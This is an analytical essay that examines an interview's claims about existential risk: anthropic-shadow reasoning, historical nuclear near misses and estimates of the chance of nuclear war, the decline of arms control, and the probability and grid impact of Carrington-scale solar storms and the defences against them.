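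A numerical example shows what happens to the factor of 5.5 under Thomas's answer. Suppose the Earth has been through 11 periods and had one eruption, which life survived. Suppose also that the true rate is either one eruption in 11 periods or one in two, and that life has a one-in-ten chance of surviving each eruption. Among histories with survivors, the higher rate produces exactly one eruption more often, so the count favours it by about 3.9 to 1. This is the effect Ćirković and his co-authors describe. But the chance of surviving all 11 periods is 39% at the lower rate and only 0.14% at the higher one, which favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Together, the count and the survival favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1, the same ratio as for a coin that came up heads once in 11 tosses.

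Thomas finds the 2010 paper's exact position hard to decipher, but thinks it concentrates on the count and neglects what survival had already shown. A fishing net with six-inch holes illustrates the mistake. Catching only big fish in such a net is normally no evidence about whether there are small ones. But if somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small fish. Similarly, people could not have observed their own extinction, but their existence is still informative.

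The most debatable step treats eruptions like coin tosses, even though eruptions affect how many people ever live. Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Jessica Taylor's essay *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* applies two of the main rival rules to the Cold War. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random observer in whichever universe exists. Under the self-indication assumption, you also treat universes with more observers as more likely to begin with.

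Taylor's example starts with two equally likely worlds. A cold war would cause extinction with 99% probability in the high-risk world and 10% in the low-risk world. A billion people live before the cold war, and another billion live after it if humanity survives. Under either rule, someone who knows they live after the cold war should favour the low-risk world by 90 to 1. But for someone who doesn't yet know when they live, the chance of being in the high-risk world is 50% under the first rule and about 44% under the second.

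The agreement depends on Taylor's stated condition that all the worlds not yet ruled out have the same population. Her example stops counting people soon after the cold war. If high-risk worlds also had shorter futures, the self-sampling assumption would make them more probable again, because an early place in history is less surprising when less history follows. This is the doomsday argument, which may be a reason for pessimism, but a different one from a bias in the historical record.

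Taylor also relays Michael Vassar's point that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, who would rebuild. If such wars were common, many observers should therefore be living after one, with evidence of the mass deaths in the ground.

Some researchers still defend the anthropic shadow. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) argues that every habitable planet may face some minimum level of natural danger, in which case there are no safer worlds where observers would be more likely to find themselves. That reply concerns hazards like asteroids and runaway warming. Turchin is more hesitant about nuclear war, which probably wouldn't kill everyone, so the effect should be weak, but which would destroy universities and leave fewer people who think about these questions. It is hard to see why this should matter much, since a survivor who had never heard of the anthropic shadow would still know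 that there had been a war.

Turchin also compares typical waiting times of 10, 100 and 1,000 years before a nuclear war, and thinks that 75 years of peace support the middle one. If these are medians, the chance of 75 peaceful years is about 0.6%, 59% and 95% respectively. The evidence therefore almost rules out 10 years, but slightly favours 1,000 years over 100. Turchin rejects 1,000 years because people would then be living surprisingly early, which is the doomsday argument again. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise argues against taking comfort from the decades since the first nuclear test. Taylor challenges people who hold such views to state a rule for reasoning about observers that leads to them, and then apply it to other cases. For nuclear war, at least, the critics have the stronger argument.

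### Near misses

Sandberg had tried to measure the shadow more directly by looking at near misses, incidents that could have led to nuclear war. The most famous occurred on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet warning system Oko seemed to show five incoming American missiles. According to *Petrov Day, nuclear risk, and related discussions* (2023), procedure required the engineer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, to report the alarm. But he waited for corroborating evidence, apparently because he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles. Sandberg says that confirming the attack would most likely have triggered retaliation. That is hard to know, since Petrov could not order a launch himself and his superiors would still have had to act on his report.

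Sandberg's other example is from the Cuban missile crisis. He says a bear climbed the fence of a military base near Winnipeg and set off an alarm. Someone had connected the alarm to the wrong system at a nearby air base, so bomber pilots rushed to their planes. A man in a jeep then drove out and blocked their way.

Scott Sagan's history of American nuclear accidents, *The Limits of Safety* (1993), supports the outline of the story but not all its details. The fence was in Duluth, Minnesota, where a guard shot at the intruder and raised the alarm on 25 October 1962. The faulty wiring was at Volk Field in Wisconsin. The aircraft, which did not take off, were interceptors carrying nuclear weapons to shoot down Soviet planes, rather than bombers that would have attacked the Soviet Union. The danger was that their pilots believed a war had begun.

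In Sandberg's model, the world moves at random between safer and more dangerous states, one of which leaves no observers. People can only look back on histories that avoided that state, and those histories also tend to have avoided the states next to it. In a simplified version, if an average of ten dangerous incidents begin at random times each decade and half of all incidents end in extinction, people in worlds that survive the decade will remember five incidents on average. If nine in ten incidents end in extinction, survivors will remember an average of one.

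A nuclear war is more likely to kill everyone if the arsenals are huge, so if the anthropic shadow were strong, survivors should see few near misses from the years when arsenals were largest. Sandberg found roughly the opposite, and concluded that correcting for the shadow would less than double his estimate. Wiblin had expected a long list of near misses to make the risk look higher. He suggests that the decision to launch must be very rare even after an alarm, and Sandberg thinks that is a good way of looking at it. On this view, the Petrov incident is slightly reassuring.

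Sandberg calls this a very weak update and says he wouldn't take it to disarmament talks in Geneva. He is right to be careful, because more missiles and radars also mean more false alarms, so near misses could have peaked with the arsenals even if the shadow had hidden many of them. The simplified version has the same weakness, because five remembered incidents mean little unless one knows that about ten began. Governments also decide which incidents become public. Outsiders can't check how the model handles any of this. Turchin's paper cites a 2018 manuscript by Sandberg, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Stuart Armstrong, *Nuclear war near misses and anthropic shadows*, as still in preparation. It seems never to have been published, and the interview is the only account found of the results.

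Near misses are useful for estimating how often an alarm or a crisis escalates, even if there is no anthropic shadow. If there were ten famous near misses and each had a 25% chance of ending in war, the chance of getting through them all would have been only about 6%. The world may have been very lucky, but 25% is probably too high for most of them.

### Other estimates, and the end of the treaties

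Another way to estimate the risk is to break the path to war into steps and multiply their probabilities. Hellman did this in a 2008 article, *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence*, for crises like the one over Cuba. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, or 6% a year, and one of the three did. He put the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the chance that this use grows into full-scale war, at 10% to 50% each. The product is 0.02% to 0.5% a year. This overlaps with Sandberg's range but covers only one route to war, so the total risk should be higher. The last two probabilities are judgements, and they account for the whole 25-fold range in the result.

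Surveys of experts are no more precise, and their definitions vary widely. In 2005 the office of US senator Richard Lugar asked specialists for the chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world within ten years. The average answer was 29%, or about 3.4% a year. The ten years passed without an attack, which is weak evidence against the forecast.

In a more careful survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts on nuclear issues and forecasters with strong records for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045. The median was 5% among the experts and 1% among the forecasters, or roughly 0.24% and 0.05% a year. These figures are lower than Sandberg's partly because a limited nuclear war might kill fewer than ten million people and so wouldn't count. The definition doesn't explain the fivefold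 difference between the two groups, since both answered the same question.

Arms control has weakened since the interview. The treaty banning American and Russian land-based intermediate-range missiles ended in August 2019. The United States left the Open Skies agreement on observation flights in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limited both countries' long-range weapons, and later that year it withdrew its ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests. New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated China's stockpile at about 280 warheads in 2018 and at least 600 in 2025.

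Sandberg's calculation doesn't account for any of this. Its median has fallen from 0.97% to 0.84% only because more years have passed without a war, and it would have fallen just as much if every treaty had survived.

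## Solar storms and the power grid

Sandberg worries about solar storms because so much depends on electricity. He doesn't expect a storm to kill many people directly, but without power, people can't easily communicate, pay for things or organise repairs, so a long and widespread blackout could cause civilisation to collapse.

### From the Sun to the transformer

The danger to power grids, called "solar flares" in the interview, comes from coronal mass ejections, which are clouds of magnetised plasma (electrically charged gas). A flare is a burst of radiation that reaches the Earth in about eight minutes and can interrupt radio. An ejection often leaves the Sun in the same eruption as a flare but travels much more slowly. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) recorded a flare on the morning of 11 November 2025, and the accompanying ejection arrived almost 33 hours later.

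When the cloud hits the Earth's magnetic field, the field wobbles, most strongly if the cloud's own field points south, opposite to the Earth's. This changing magnetic field creates an electric field along the ground. The electric field's strength depends heavily on the rock below. The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2025) mapped the electric fields that a storm like the one of 1859 would produce and found the greatest danger in the eastern and midwestern United States.

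A long power line, connected to the ground at both ends, picks up this voltage along its whole length. Suppose the field is 5 volts per kilometre and the line is 100 km long. That gives 500 volts, which is tiny for a line that carries hundreds of thousands. But if the circuit has a resistance of only 5 ohms, the current is

5 V/km × 100 km ÷ 5 Ω = 100 A

A longer line also has more resistance, so doubling the length less than doubles the current. If the line accounts for 3 of the 5 ohms and the equipment at its ends for the other 2, then 200 km of line gives 1,000 volts across 8 ohms, or 125 amperes.

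This current takes between ten seconds and 15 minutes to complete a cycle, so for a transformer built for 50 or 60 cycles a second, it is effectively direct current. Oughton, Bor and colleagues (2024) describe its effects on transformers in *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling*. A transformer's iron core normally magnetises in alternating directions. The induced current pushes steadily in one direction, so for half of each cycle of the grid's alternating current, the core is saturated and can't magnetise any further. Metal parts and insulation heat up. The transformer also distorts the smooth wave of the alternating current and draws far more reactive power, which the grid needs to hold its voltage steady. The distortion can cause protective switches to disconnect working equipment.

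A solar storm can overheat transformers, which may take more than a year to replace, or pull down the voltage until the grid switches itself off, perhaps for a few hours. Most disagreement about solar storms is over which of these would happen on a large scale.

### Three storms

Researchers often measure a storm by its Dst, the average drop in magnetic field strength at four observatories near the equator, in nanotesla (nT). They estimate that the Carrington event of 1859, named after an astronomer who saw the flare, reached 850 nT, about 3% of the normal field. Lloyd's reports in *Solar storm risk to the north American electric grid* (2013) that telegraph wires sparked and shocked operators, and that the network failed across Europe and North America and in parts of Asia and Australia.

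The storm of March 1989 reached 589 nT. Quebec's grid, run by Hydro-Québec, failed within 90 seconds, and more than six million people lost power for about nine hours, according to *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (2026). Distorted currents had tripped the devices that supported the grid's voltage. Excess voltage damaged two transformers, and a nuclear plant in New Jersey had to remove another from service. Lloyd's puts the economic cost at C$13.2 billion, while Oughton and colleagues give total repair costs of US$13.2 million. The matching digits suggest that the Lloyd's figure mistakenly gives billions instead of millions.

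In May 2024 the largest storm in about 20 years reached 412 nT, according to SpaceWeatherLive's *Solar Cycle 25*. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces standards for the grid, reviewed what happened. *Monitoring Space Weather Effects on the North American Grid* (Olson, 2026) reports that the system supplied every customer throughout the three days. Induced currents were the highest in NERC's records, which begin in 2013, and passed 90 amperes in five of its six regions, close to the 100 in the example above. Grid companies reported only five equipment problems, three of them in devices that control voltage.

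A weaker storm (238 nT) in November 2025 produced auroras as far south as Florida. Olson had received no reports of storm-related equipment outages for that year.

### How often a Carrington storm comes

Sandberg's return period of 150 years matches the central estimate in the Lloyd's report, which gives a range of 100 to 250 years. The figure rests on old records of auroras seen unusually far south. Chronicles from the Middle East and North Africa describe five displays on the scale of the Carrington event between 817 and 1570, or one every 151 years. East Asian records contain two intense storms in about 510 years. Even if the chroniclers missed nothing, five events in 753 years would be compatible with a true return period anywhere from about 65 to 460 years.

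A 150-year return period means about a 6.5% chance of a storm each decade. Sandberg finds it "kind of disturbing" that the last such storm was in 1859, but if storms arrive at random, a gap of 159 years has about a 35% chance and doesn't make another one due. If anything, the long gap is mildly reassuring, because it is 2.6 times as likely with a return period of 250 years as with one of 100. Storms cluster around the peak of the Sun's 11-year cycle and the years just after it, but the risk doesn't build up over centuries. The geophysicist Anna Kelbert likewise says in Slashdot's *Where a Massive Solar Storm Could Take Down the US Power Grid* (2026), a repost of a CNN report, that the next one could come in a week or in centuries.

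Published estimates differ far more than the Lloyd's range suggests. In 2012, the astronomer Peter Riley calculated a 12% chance per decade. David Roodman, working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, first estimated 0.33%. He later raised this to 0.70% in *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic “Big One”*, which the episode links to.

| Estimate | Chance per decade | Return period |
|---|---|---|
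| Riley | 12% | about 80 years |
| Jeffrey Love, USGS | about 10% | about 100 years |
| Lloyd’s, used by Sandberg | 6.5% | 150 years |
| Roodman, Open Philanthropy | 0.70% | about 1,400 years |

Riley and Roodman disagree mainly about how quickly storms become rarer as they get larger. Suppose that each decade has 64 storms above 100 nT and one above 400 nT, which is roughly right. These figures fit a power law, in which every doubling of size makes storms eight times rarer, but they also fit an exponential, in which every additional 50 nT makes storms half as common. For a storm above 850 nT, the power law gives about a 10% chance per decade and the exponential about 0.2%. Modern records contain no storm of that size with which to test the two curves.

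Roodman finds that a power law fits the recorded storms poorly and prefers a curve with a thinner tail. But when he tested his methods on millions of simulated data sets, most of the methods gave ranges that were too narrow. The method that performed best gives a 95% interval from 0% to 11.6% per decade, the top of which is close to Riley's figure. Sandberg's 6.5% is about nine times Roodman's best estimate but well inside this interval. The 150-year figure is one reasonable guess, though it probably overstates the risk.

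Tree rings show that the Sun can produce more extreme outbursts than the one in 1859. In 2012 Fusa Miyake and colleagues reported a sharp rise in radioactive carbon in Japanese cedars from the years 774–775, and researchers have since found several similar spikes. The usual explanation is an enormous burst of fast particles from the Sun. Such particles would endanger satellites and air crews, but changes in the magnetic field are what drive currents through power lines. Tree rings don't record those changes, so the spikes can't be compared with the Carrington event on the Dst scale.

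Dst itself has a similar problem, since readings near the equator are a poor guide to the field under a power line in Wisconsin. The May 2024 storm was smaller than the 1989 storm by Dst, yet Oughton and colleagues place its peak electric fields in the United States between those of a 50-year and a 100-year storm. Extreme storms may also be worse than a simple extrapolation implies. YubaNet's *Extreme solar storms can hit Earth harder than thought* (2026), an article from the University of Alaska Fairbanks, reports that scientists may be underestimating how strongly the Earth's magnetic field responds to them.

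### Burnt-out transformers or a tripped grid

The Lloyd's report estimates that a Carrington-size storm would leave 20 to 40 million Americans without power for between 16 days and two years, at a cost of $0.6–2.6 trillion. Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Warns of Perils Related to Electric Grid Transformer Failure* (2010) quotes an earlier estimate from the US National Academy of Sciences of $1–2 trillion, with four to ten years for a full recovery. Lloyd's simulated the currents, estimated how hot each transformer would get, and assumed that most failures would occur in those that passed a critical temperature. The location of the failures matters more than their number, because ten or twenty ruined transformers around one large city could cause a long blackout there.

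Transformers have failed in solar storms. Besides the one in New Jersey, twelve in South Africa had to be taken out of service after the storms of October 2003, even though engineers had thought the country was too close to the equator to be at risk.

NERC's *Effects of Geomagnetic Disturbances on the Bulk Power System* (2012) concluded, by contrast, that the most likely worst case is unstable voltage rather than the mass destruction of transformers. The industry's example of such a collapse is the blackout of August 2003, which was not caused by the Sun. It cut off about 50 million people in North America, and power returned within days because the equipment was mostly intact. An overview by Open Philanthropy adds that NERC expected only older transformers to be at risk, and that the US Department of Homeland Security could trace the more extreme damage estimates to a single source, the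 engineer John Kappenman. However, Lloyd's commissioned its own modelling, so its figures don't just repeat his.

Newer models of overheating give much smaller numbers than Lloyd's. Oughton and colleagues combined the electric fields, a map of 10,464 American substations and a model of the economy. In their draft, a 100-year storm cuts power to 4.1 million people and costs $1.45 billion a day, and a 250-year storm cuts power to 5.7 million and costs $2.04 billion a day. The published version gives 5.1 million people affected, according to the CNN report. At $2.04 billion a day, a blackout would have to last almost ten months to reach Lloyd's lowest figure.

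Oughton and colleagues call their results a lower bound because they leave out voltage collapse and failures that spread from one part of the grid to another. Other assumptions raise their estimates. They assume every site experiences its own worst field at the same moment, and they count a wrongly tripped switch as a failure along with a ruined transformer. The correlation between the model's currents and those measured in Tennessee in May 2024 ranged from 0.02 at one site to 0.70 at another, so the model is better at estimating the scale of the problem than at predicting which substations would fail.

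In *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms*, Rivers, Gajewski and Denkenberger (2024) of ALLFED, a charity that prepares for global food crises, modelled a more extreme storm, one expected once in 10,000 years. In their model, it leaves about 1% of people in Europe and North America without power for months or longer. That is over 11 million people, which would be a disaster but nowhere near a global collapse. They extrapolated from 37 years of data at one station in California, and reviewers warned that the results for particular regions could be wrong by orders of magnitude. ALLFED couldn't afford to revise the paper and released it with the criticisms listed at the front.

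The evidence so far suggests that solar storms threaten the grid more through voltage collapse than through transformer heating. The 1989 Quebec blackout was a voltage collapse. In May 2024 the grid stayed stable despite high currents, and most of the few equipment problems were in devices that control voltage rather than in transformers. But Oughton and colleagues estimate that the strongest fields in 2024 were about 12 volts per kilometre, compared with 25 in a 100-year storm. Heating could become much more important at twice that field strength. The most plausible bad outcome is a very large blackout that ends within days for most people but lasts for months in a few places.

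### Warnings, safe modes and spare parts

Sandberg wants satellites to spot an ejection early enough for operators to put the grid into a safe mode, much as Japanese high-speed trains brake when sensors detect an earthquake. Satellites can see an ejection leave the Sun a day or more before it arrives, but they can't tell which way its magnetic field points until it reaches them, about 1.5 million km from the Earth. In the storm of 10 October 2026, the solar wind peaked at 904 km/s, according to *Severe Geomagnetic Storm Hits Earth as Solar Wind Peaks at 904 km/s* (2026). At that speed, the final warning comes about 28 minutes before the ejection reaches the Earth. Microsoft Research's *Forecasting space weather risks on power grids* (2026) describes a machine-learning system that predicts, 30 to 60 minutes ahead, where damage is likely.

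Half an hour's warning is enough if grid operators already have a plan. New Zealand's grid company had one from mid-2023 and first used it in the May 2024 storm, and nobody lost power. Mac Manus (2025), in *Implementing Geomagnetically Induced Currents Mitigation During the May 2024 Gannon G5*, reports that the current at a transformer in Dunedin peaked at about 113 amperes. Modelling suggests it would have reached about 200 without the plan. NERC says North American operators scheduled extra generation and cancelled some maintenance. Sandberg had thought a safe mode might require temporary blackouts, but none were needed in a storm of this size.

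Blocking devices, a more permanent defence, are capacitors in a transformer's ground connection that stop direct current and let alternating current through. In 2013 Lloyd's put the price at $100,000 each, or $100 million for the 1,000 most vulnerable American transformers. Oughton's 100-year storm would cost $14.5 million a year on average even if the blackout lasted only one day, so devices that prevented all the damage would pay for themselves in about seven years. Real devices would prevent less and may cost more, but a longer blackout would raise the benefit. *Assessing the economic benefits of space weather mitigation investment decisions* (2025) also finds such spending highly cost-effective for New Zealand.

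Spare transformers matter if the other defences fail, but Sandberg says they are too expensive for companies to keep many. In 2013 a new one took 5 to 16 months to arrive, and by 2025 buyers were commonly waiting two years or more because factories couldn't keep up with demand. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, is more hopeful. According to Power Magazine, the institute thinks temporary transformers could be in place within days and run until permanent ones arrived. This would help less if hundreds of transformers failed across a continent than if a few failed in one city.

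### Wall Street and the resin factory

Sandberg illustrates the shortage of spare transformers with Hurricane Sandy in 2012. He says Wall Street, "the richest spot on earth", was without power for one or two weeks because nobody could replace a flooded transformer. This is exaggerated, since the New York Stock Exchange reopened after two days and most of Lower Manhattan had power again within about five, though some buildings with flooded basements waited much longer. The example shows that even rich places can't get specialised parts immediately, but also that a grid can often route power around the damage.

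His other story is about a fire in the early 1990s at a Japanese factory that made a resin for encasing computer chips. The price of memory chips soared. There was such a fire in 1993, at a Sumitomo Chemical plant that supplied more than half of the world's resin of this kind. But Sandberg's figure of about one ton for annual world production can't be right, since a ton split among even a billion chips is only a milligram each. The shortage eased fairly soon, as chipmakers used their stocks and turned to other suppliers.

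In both cases, help came from places the disaster hadn't reached. Wiblin fears that a global blackout would stop the factories that make replacement parts, and that recovery could then take far longer than months. Sandberg answers that nobody understands this kind of risk well, and that even insurers, who pay for the interruptions, can't model their causes. The model by Rivers and colleagues gives some reason to think that most factories would keep their power, but it doesn't show that the ones that make replacement parts would.

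### Natural and human-made risks

Sandberg thinks a solar storm could crash civilisation but would be very unlikely to cause extinction. If Carrington-size storms happen once every 150 years, humans have lived through about 2,000 of them in 300,000 years. This is excellent evidence that the storms themselves don't kill people, but it doesn't show how a society that depends on electricity would fare, because such societies have existed for only about a century. Even a blackout that killed a great many people in cities would leave farmers and others who could manage without a grid.

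Other natural hazards are rarer or slower. Sandberg cites an estimate that a nearby supernova causes a mass extinction about once in 100 million years, and says a returning ice age would give people decades or centuries to adapt. He suspects that if a natural hazard destroys humanity, it will be one that is still unknown, since scientists have understood supervolcanoes for only a few decades and once dismissed reports of rocks falling from the sky as hoaxes. But humanity has also survived any unknown natural hazards for 300,000 years, so they can't be very frequent either.

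Nuclear weapons and other new technologies have no such record, which is the best reason to agree with Sandberg that most of the extinction risk comes from human activity. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.1% a year, the bottom of his range, and only one such war in a thousand would kill everyone, the risk of extinction would still be one in a million a year, a hundred times the risk from supernovae.

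The two kinds of risk can also combine. *The Economic Costs of Solar Storms* (Sidder, 2026) describes how a solar storm jammed American early-warning radars in 1967 and US leaders at first suspected the Soviet Union. Solar forecasters identified the real cause in time.
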